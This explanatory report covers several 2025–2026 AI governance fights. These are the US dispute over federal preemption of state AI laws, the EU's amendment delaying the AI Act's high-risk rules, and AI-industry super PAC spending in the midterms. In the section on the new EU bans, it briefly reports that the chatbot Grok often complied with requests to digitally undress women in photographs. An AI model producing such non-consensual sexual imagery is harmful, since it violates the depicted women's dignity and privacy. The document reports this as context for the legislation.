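Developers generally train a model once and sell it across the country. A large state with strict rules can therefore decide how companies build models for people who have no vote there. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, complained in a letter quoted by S&P Global that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". Trump argued, according to Fortune (2026), that state rules were too risky in a race with China. If regulation would make the United States lose that race, a strict federal law would be as dangerous as a strict state one.

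The best reason for a national standard concerns safety more than cost. As Lofgren and Eshoo had argued against SB 1047, a state cannot keep out a dangerous model published elsewhere in the country, whereas a federal ban would cover every state. Federal testers also have access to classified knowledge, as Lehane had pointed out, and only the federal government can negotiate limits with China. People who most fear catastrophe therefore have good reason to want national rules, provided the rules are strong.

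Defenders of state authority doubt that federal protections would stay strong, because an administration can leave a law it dislikes unenforced, whereas fifty attorneys general are harder to win over. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of violating their consumer protection laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The June draft would probably have allowed such cases, because consumer protection laws do not specifically regulate AI development, but a broader preemption clause might have blocked them.

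States can also correct their mistakes sooner. Colorado passed a law that its governor came to regret, then rewrote it before it took effect, and the error affected no other state. When the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, California's legislature was free to close it. If federal law set the maximum, California would have to wait for Congress, which may take years to revisit a subject.

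A federal minimum would give people in every state some protection and leave legislatures free to add more, but it would not give companies the uniform rules they have asked for. Developers could comply with every state's law at little extra expense if most states copied an existing one, as New York copied California's. If states instead write conflicting or badly drafted rules, the patchwork that Thierer predicted could develop. The June draft's three-year limit was a reasonable way to manage this uncertainty, because Congress would have had to decide again after seeing the federal rules at work.

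### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and Congress has not passed any of the bills described here. Any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats, who won the midterms, will then take control, which should make a federal minimum more likely. Trump could still veto one, and his 2025 order calls for a national framework that forbids conflicting state laws. Colorado's replacement law and New York's RAISE Act are both due to take effect on January 1, before the new Congress meets.

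## How the European Union came to delay and simplify the AI Act

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, the European Union amended its AI Act and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. Companies had been asking for a delay for more than a year, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were late, so either or both could explain the postponement.

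### The timetable and the missing standards

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2, 2025, along with a duty on companies to teach their staff about AI. The duties on providers of general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, had until August 2, 2026, to comply. Providers of systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, had a year longer.

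The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms. A provider must, for example, train its system on sufficiently representative data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Legislators left the details to European technical standards, called harmonised standards. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the part of the law it covers. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself how much accuracy is appropriate and defend its decision. Providers of some biometric systems must also use an outside assessor if no standard exists, instead of assessing the systems themselves.

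In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline by a wide margin. Its members, many of them from companies, had to reach consensus on subjects such as risks to fundamental rights, for which ordinary product standards offered little precedent. Public authorities were also late. When the Commission later proposed amending the Act, it cited delays in naming national regulators and the bodies that certify products, as well as missing guidance, much of which the Commission itself was preparing.

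Late standards were a good reason to delay the high-risk duties, but they did not make a delay necessary, because the duties did not legally depend on them. Companies could have shown compliance in other ways, and the Act allowed the Commission to adopt its own specifications if standards were missing.

### The turn toward competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He blamed expensive energy, scarce investment and too much regulation, among other causes. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites his argument that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and keep new firms out of markets. Draghi wanted simpler law in general, with special consideration for small and medium-sized companies.

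Two months later EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". According to the Council's June 2026 press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission then proposed ten packages of amendments, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defense. The program gave AI companies an opportunity they had lacked in 2023, but their lobbying cannot explain a program that broad.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive,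 objected that only large technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

On the day the Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, denied that the Commission was cutting rules because of American pressure. The Commission cannot have made the liability decision in response to a speech given the same day, but officials in Brussels already knew what the new administration thought of their rules.

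### The Code of Practice

American officials and companies focused that spring on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements for such models. Independent experts began drafting it in the fall of 2024, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most powerful ones.

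Executives at Meta and Google attacked drafts of the Code in February 2025, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose it. Companies particularly disliked the provisions on copyright and on testing by outside evaluators. Campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings.

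The experts made some concessions. In the March 2025 draft, they moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers must always assess to a list of risks to consider, but they kept outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions. After the Code came out on July 10, 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

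The Code was published more than two months late, about three weeks before the duties it was meant to explain took effect. This left companies little time to prepare for the rules on models, but the EU kept the start date of August 2, 2025.

### "Stop the clock"

By June 2025 the campaign had widened from the Code to the Act. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, urged EU leaders to pause the Act, and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also wanted a pause. On July 3 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years. The signatories included the chief executives of Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to take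 effect a month later.

Most of the signatories, like those of the executives' letter of 2023, ran companies that buy AI or build it into products. The high-risk rules would affect many of these companies directly. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst founded the group behind the letter, the EU AI Champions Initiative. Some large European companies wanted more than a pause. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, said he had not signed because the letter did not go far enough.

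A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no stopping of the clock, no grace period and no pause. In September Draghi called for the high-risk stage to be delayed until its drawbacks were better understood. In November the Commission proposed the delay it had ruled out in July. The standards had already missed their deadline by July, so their lateness alone does not explain the reversal, although by the fall it was clearer that they would not be ready in time.

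### From the proposal to the Regulation

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start only after the Commission confirmed that standards, or other tools such as guidelines, were available. Stand-alone systems would then have six months to comply, and systems in products would have 12. If the tools never became available, the rules would still apply from a final deadline for each type of system.

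If the Commission had confirmed on March 1, 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from September 1, 2027 and to products from March 1, 2028. Without confirmation, they would have applied from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

The Council and Parliament both preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on its negotiating position of March 2026, gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. It is hard for a company to plan around a date that depends on when a committee finishes its work. But lawmakers chose the Commission's final deadlines, the latest the rules could have started under its proposal. In the example above, providers of stand-alone systems gain another three months and makers of products another five, even though the standards are ready.

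Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final dates.

| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Six months after tools are ready; December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after tools are ready; August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
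| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems | None | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change | No change |

The delay is therefore 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. It will last much longer for some systems, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design. A company that sells one unit of a type and model before that date can keep selling others of the same design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from launch. Systems intended for public authorities must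 comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. Because companies update most software often, the effect of the exception will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

### What lawmakers softened

The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to promote that understanding. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected this change alone to save companies €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum €429.5 million it hoped to save them. Under the Regulation, companies must still take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

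Industrial machinery received the largest exemption, and most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where those laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the duplicate duties under the Act.

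Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a lift use less energy, for instance, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies somewhat too large to qualify as small or medium-sized can now use simplified paperwork and face lower maximum fines. Organizations that supply or use any AI system or model may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act previously allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.

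The Commission had also proposed to drop a registration duty. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The Act required the provider to register such a system in a public EU database. The Council and Parliament kept this requirement but shortened the form.

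### What they added, and what stayed

The new bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed for either purpose, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. People and businesses also break the law if they deploy a system to make this material, but not if they produce it by accident. The bans apply from December 2, 2026.

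The Regulation also gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. Developers benefit too, because they will mostly deal with one regulator instead of 27.

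The Regulation did not change the duties on the most powerful models, which negotiators had settled in December 2023, or delay the Commission's power to fine their developers, which was due to start on August 2, 2026. The signatories of the July letter had asked for a pause in these duties and did not get one. The Act also still applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to the clause that covers them.

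One amendment took away the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity throughout the EU by a formal act. The Commission might have used that power to extend the Code to developers that refused to sign it, such as Meta, though they are still bound by the Act itself.

### The evidence of corporate influence

The fullest case that companies shaped the Digital Omnibus is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence. The groups found that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These totals, which rely on companies' own declarations, show that the industry could afford a large campaign. However, they cover lobbying on all digital laws, including those on privacy and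 competition, and do not show how much the industry spent on the AI Act.

Meetings are another measure of access. Corporate Europe Observatory found that business had 87 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, while the Act was being made. The share may not have been the same during its revision. The two groups also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term, and found that the omnibus was a priority in those meetings.

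The core of their analysis is a comparison of texts. They set passages of the Commission's proposal beside quotations from lobbying papers and from companies' replies to the Commission's consultation. Most of the passages concern privacy law, which a separate bill would amend. Three concern the AI Act:

- DigitalEurope, a trade association with both European and American members, asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the standards appeared. CCIA made a similar request. The Commission proposed to tie the dates to the standards, with 12 months for products but only six for stand-alone systems.
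- DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, which also represents large American platforms, wanted the registration duty gone. The Commission proposed to delete it.
- Google asked for permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed that as well.

The matches are close, but this method cannot establish that the lobbying caused the proposals. Officials and companies may have responded to the same problem, and lobbyists often ask for what they expect to get. The groups also looked for demands that the Commission had met and did not count those it had turned down, such as Meta's demand that the EU pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. They also did not compare the proposal as systematically with what other people wanted. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official body that represents unions and civil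 society groups as well as employers, also supported tying the dates to the standards.

Their comparison is most persuasive on registration. Providers don't need technical standards to fill in a database entry, so late standards cannot explain why the Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register. The Commission said that registering systems that pose no significant risk is a disproportionate burden. That view is defensible, but the industry also holds it, and the EU's own data protection authorities disagreed with it.

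The analysis appeared in January 2026, halfway through the process, and ended with an appeal to Parliament to reject the omnibus. By July, lawmakers had rejected one of the three demands by keeping the registration duty, and had accepted the other two in altered form.

### How much the missing standards explain

For the most part, lawmakers postponed only the rules that depended on the late standards, as one would expect if those standards were the real reason for the delay. They delayed the high-risk rules but kept the duties on general-purpose models, for which the Code was available. They also gave companies less time to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. If the delay had simply been a concession to the largest American companies, it would more likely have included the rules on models, which bind those companies most directly.

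The standards also help explain why support for the delay extended beyond companies like Meta. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said its members needed the standards and official guidance before the rules applied. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought the extension was reasonable.

The missing standards do not explain the weaker duty to train staff, the lower fines for mid-sized companies or the wider use of sensitive data. They also do not show that a 16-month delay was the best response. The Commission could have written its own specifications, or regulators could have kept the original date and been lenient with companies that made an honest effort. Companies hold many of the seats on the committee that was late in producing the standards. There is no good evidence that they slowed it down on purpose, but they have little incentive to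 hurry when late standards gain them time.

The most plausible explanation is that the standards made some delay likely, and the campaign for competitiveness, led partly by companies, turned a technical postponement into a broader revision. The influence of American pressure is the hardest to assess because the pressure was public and included tariff threats, yet the EU kept the rules that American officials had attacked most directly.

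### American and European companies

European companies also wanted much of the omnibus, which campaigners usually describe as a gift to American technology companies. Some of their demands differed from those of the American companies. The table draws on Niestadt's account and on the demands that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote.

| Demand | Who made it | Result in the Regulation |
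|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Refused |
| Fix the dates at December 2027 and August 2028 | CCIA Europe | Granted |
| A year to mark AI content, for systems already on sale | CCIA Europe | Four months |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias in any system | Google | Granted, where strictly necessary |
| High-risk rules a year after the standards | European telecoms companies | Fixed dates instead |
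| Leave AI in regulated products to the laws for each sector | Business groups in a joint statement of March 2026 | Granted for machinery; possible in part for other products |
| Standards and official guidance before the rules apply | SMEunited | Delay granted, but without the link to standards |

The exemption for machinery helps European manufacturers far more than it helps Google or Meta, which do not make machine tools. Niestadt describes the joint statement as a warning about overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. Makers of industrial robots already have to prove under the machinery law that their products are safe, so they had some reason to object to proving it again under the AI Act. The American companies mostly asked for changes that would apply to all kinds of software.

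The smallest companies were less interested in changing the law. In the Commission's consultation, they asked mainly for guidance, support tools and simpler ways to comply. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which in 2023 had wanted duties on large model developers, called the omnibus a step forward but argued that simplification would not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It wanted public authorities to favor European suppliers.

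### Consultations, civil society and the vote

The Commission sought public input in 2025. Three consultations that spring and summer, each mainly about another subject, drew 718 responses in total, and a call for evidence that fall drew 513. A separate survey drew answers from 106 small and medium-sized companies. These are tiny numbers for a union of about 450 million people, and most respondents to such consultations have a professional interest in the subject.

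Respondents to the consultations disagreed about the delay. According to Niestadt, several business representatives asked the Commission to revise the timetable, while NGOs and individual citizens disputed the need to do so. The Commission's summary emphasized agreement, reporting that feedback "converged on the need for a simplified application" of some digital rules, with some differences over particular measures. The Commission also did not conduct an impact assessment, the formal study of a proposal's likely effects and alternatives, saying the amendments were technical. Its guidelines call for an assessment when it has a choice between policies, and the range of options that companies and campaigners proposed suggests that it had such a choice.

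Civil society groups and trade unions warned against reopening the Act shortly before the proposal appeared. In February 2026 they wrote again to ask lawmakers to restore the registration duty. The European consumer organization BEUC, an association of European doctors and the data protection authorities all supported this request, and the Council restored a simplified version of the duty in March. As with the industry's successes, the campaign may not have caused the change, because the Council may have had its own reasons. But the result shows that well-organized critics without much money could get a text changed.

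Ordinary people seem to have influenced the new bans more than the other changes to the Act. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) links the ban to public anger over such images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include such a ban, but the Council and Parliament both added one in March 2026. The closest thing to a public backlash was therefore a demand for more regulation, and no comparable anger pushed lawmakers to delay the high-risk rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, taken a month after the proposal, Germans preferred to put safety ahead of innovation.

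Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
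| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Not in a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Members voted on the delay and the bans together, so the result is a poor measure of support for either. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Both groups still welcomed the ban on tools that digitally undress people, and most Greens voted in favor of the combined measure. The Socialists had called the Commission's wider digital package unacceptable deregulation in November, but most of them also voted for the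 measure after lawmakers restored some safeguards.

The two members who steered the law through Parliament described it differently in *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of extending certain timelines while preserving the Act's structure.

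Of the 174 members who abstained, 135 belonged to the three groups to the right of the European People's Party, which held that the simplification did not go far enough. The Patriots tried to have Parliament reject the deal but lost by 468 votes to 135. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had warned in January of an alliance between these parties and the large technology companies, but most of the right did not vote for the delay.

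## Industry money in elections: Leading the Future and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate struck out the moratorium, several technology investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a campaign fund of more than $100 million. Its largest backers included Andreessen Horowitz, which had asked Congress earlier that year to override state restrictions on developing AI models.

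The Senate vote helps explain the timing. A campaign fund can help replace some members and worry the rest, while lobbyists can only try to persuade those already in office. State legislatures were also still writing AI laws. The launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the network's first states. The first three have since enacted laws on frontier models.

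### Founders and funders

Leading the Future is a group of super PACs and nonprofits. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One arm, Think Big, spends in Democratic races, and another, American Mission, spends in Republican ones. A third, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy rather than candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

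Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched the Leading the Future network with Andreessen Horowitz. The other early supporters were Brockman's wife, Anna; the AI search company Perplexity; Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir; and Ron Conway, who had lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI was not among them, although reporters often describe the network as linked to the company. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

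The leaders of Leading the Future said they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists in charge, told CNBC that the network wanted a consistent national framework and did not oppose state laws as such. He cited its support for New York's RAISE Act as evidence. But the network supported that law only after Governor Hochul had weakened it, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

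### The cryptocurrency model

Vlasto had also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) noted that Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and planned to score candidates, as another crypto group did. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had funded both Fairshake and Leading the Future. Conway had broken with Fairshake in 2024 because it spent $12 million on advertisements for the opponent of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio.

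Fairshake built a very large fund, used some of it to punish a few critics, and used the rest to support friendly candidates in both parties. Crypto groups spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, including $40 million on the Ohio race, which Brown lost. Congress later passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

It is not clear that the money defeated Brown, since Trump won Ohio easily that year. But it could still influence other members of Congress who believed that it might have. The method also suited crypto regulation because few voters cared much about it, so a politician could change position without losing many votes. AI was already more familiar to voters in 2025, and the industry soon faced a well-funded network on the other side.

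### Meta's committees

Meta set up separate committees focused on state governments. It announced one for California in August 2025 and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, the next month. Republican strategist Brian Baker runs the national committee with a Democratic consulting firm. "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future," Baker said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2025).

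By February 2026 Meta had committed $65 million to state races and added two committees, one for each party, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The new committees began with Republican candidates in Texas, where Meta was building three data centers, and at least four legislative races in Illinois. State races were a sensible target for a company worried about state laws, because state legislators had written nearly all the American rules that bound AI developers and their campaigns usually cost far less than a race for Congress.

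### Public First and Anthropic's money

Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party. Its priorities include making developers disclose how they manage risks and keeping state laws in force unless Congress passes stronger ones. Carson said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that candidates should not have to fear "that the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy.

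Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) complained that "vast resources" had gone to organizations opposing AI safeguards. The company gave another $20 million in July and said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). Even with that restriction, paying for the group's educational work leaves it more of its other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First, a gift the company's restriction did not cover.

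Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, but it said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Both networks depended on wealthy people and companies in the AI industry, and the contest was largely between elites. They also disagreed less than one might expect from their advertising budgets. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted comprehensive federal rules, and Vlasto accepted the need for some safeguards.

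### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person in the country. It votes heavily for Democrats, so the primary would effectively decide who represented it. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November and soon promised to spend at least $10 million against him. According to Bores (2026), its founders said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

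The network ultimately spent about $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $13 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Some tallies are higher because they include other groups. City & State (2026) cites a count of around $18 million in support of Bores, which includes spending by a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

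Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, on June 23, 2026. Lasher led by 39 percent to 35, or about 4,300 votes, in the election-night figures in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026).

Leading the Future had defeated its target, but the winner, Lasher, was not an ally. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment".

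The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is partisan, but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) also concluded that the many messages had mainly raised Bores's profile. The $13 million spent in his favor explains his rise at least as well. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, for whom he had once worked, so he could well have won without the AI industry's help.

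Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, argued before the vote that one junior congressman would hardly change federal law. She thought both networks were aiming their message at other candidates, who would notice what happened to Bores. If so, the message was mixed, because Bores, who had sponsored a strong AI law, lost narrowly to another supporter of that law. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money.

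### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By January 2026, Think Big had moved from regulation to his past job at Palantir. A new advertisement accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology that helped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deport people. Bores replied that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, and his lawyers demanded that the group stop making the claim. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) noted that the attack was odd because Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future's Republican arm.

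In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not mention AI explicitly, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and came closest when it praised technology investment to "defeat China". The same network was promoting Gober as Trump's ally while attacking a Democrat for supposedly helping Trump's deportations.

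The networks discussed AI more openly when they were not asking people to vote for a candidate. Build American AI promoted federal rules in place of state ones. Public First Action began a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Bores also made AI regulation a main theme of his campaign and told voters who was paying for the attacks on him.

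Leading the Future could afford to test many messages, so if it had found that voters in these districts disliked AI regulation, it would probably have talked about regulation more. An advertisement about immigration does not show that its sponsor is ashamed of its real purpose, because campaign groups use whatever they think will move votes.

### Counting the results

Both networks could claim near-perfect records in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These figures are a poor measure of money's influence, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are already sure to win.

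White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, corrects for this. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), she used federal filings to classify $249.5 million of spending by AI and crypto groups across 171 contests. She counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates races, called it a toss-up or only leaning to one party. She judged primaries by whether the polls were close. By this method, 105 contests (61 percent) were safe bets and received 18 percent of the money, while the 44 competitive contests received 72 percent.

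*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), White's fuller count after the election, found that most of the money in competitive races had gone to the losing side. Fairshake said it had won 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Crypto groups together put about $132 million into competitive or long-shot races, and about two-thirds of it backed losing candidates.

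White's totals combine spending by the crypto and AI industries, and crypto accounts for more than two-thirds of the money. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, which returned Sherrod Brown to Washington. AI groups spent $79 million, more than a quarter of it on Bores. The totals also combine AI groups with opposing goals, so a win for Public First counts as a win for the industries' money even where Leading the Future would have regretted the result.

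Sledge's analysis, which covers only AI groups, gives a very different picture: only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Most had gone to primaries, which White counts as competitive if the polls were close. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still held $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

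The table shows where AI groups spent money on contested seats, including during the primaries. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan and the others from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Seat | AI group | What it paid for | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
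| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
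| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

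### What the results prove

The Republican lost every race in the table except Nebraska, regardless of which side of the AI debate had spent money for or against them. Public First's candidate in Alabama and Leading the Future's in South Carolina both lost. A national swing toward Democrats explains this pattern better than AI policy does. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Candidates backed by the crypto industry lost in the same swing (Grigera Naón 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*), although few people had protested against crypto.

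Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and it rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters". This would be good evidence if boosters had lost more often than other Republicans in equally close districts, but the share among the losers cannot show that, particularly in a year when Republicans were losing for many reasons. Newsweek lists Trump's popularity, the cost of living and corruption among the most discussed topics of the campaign.

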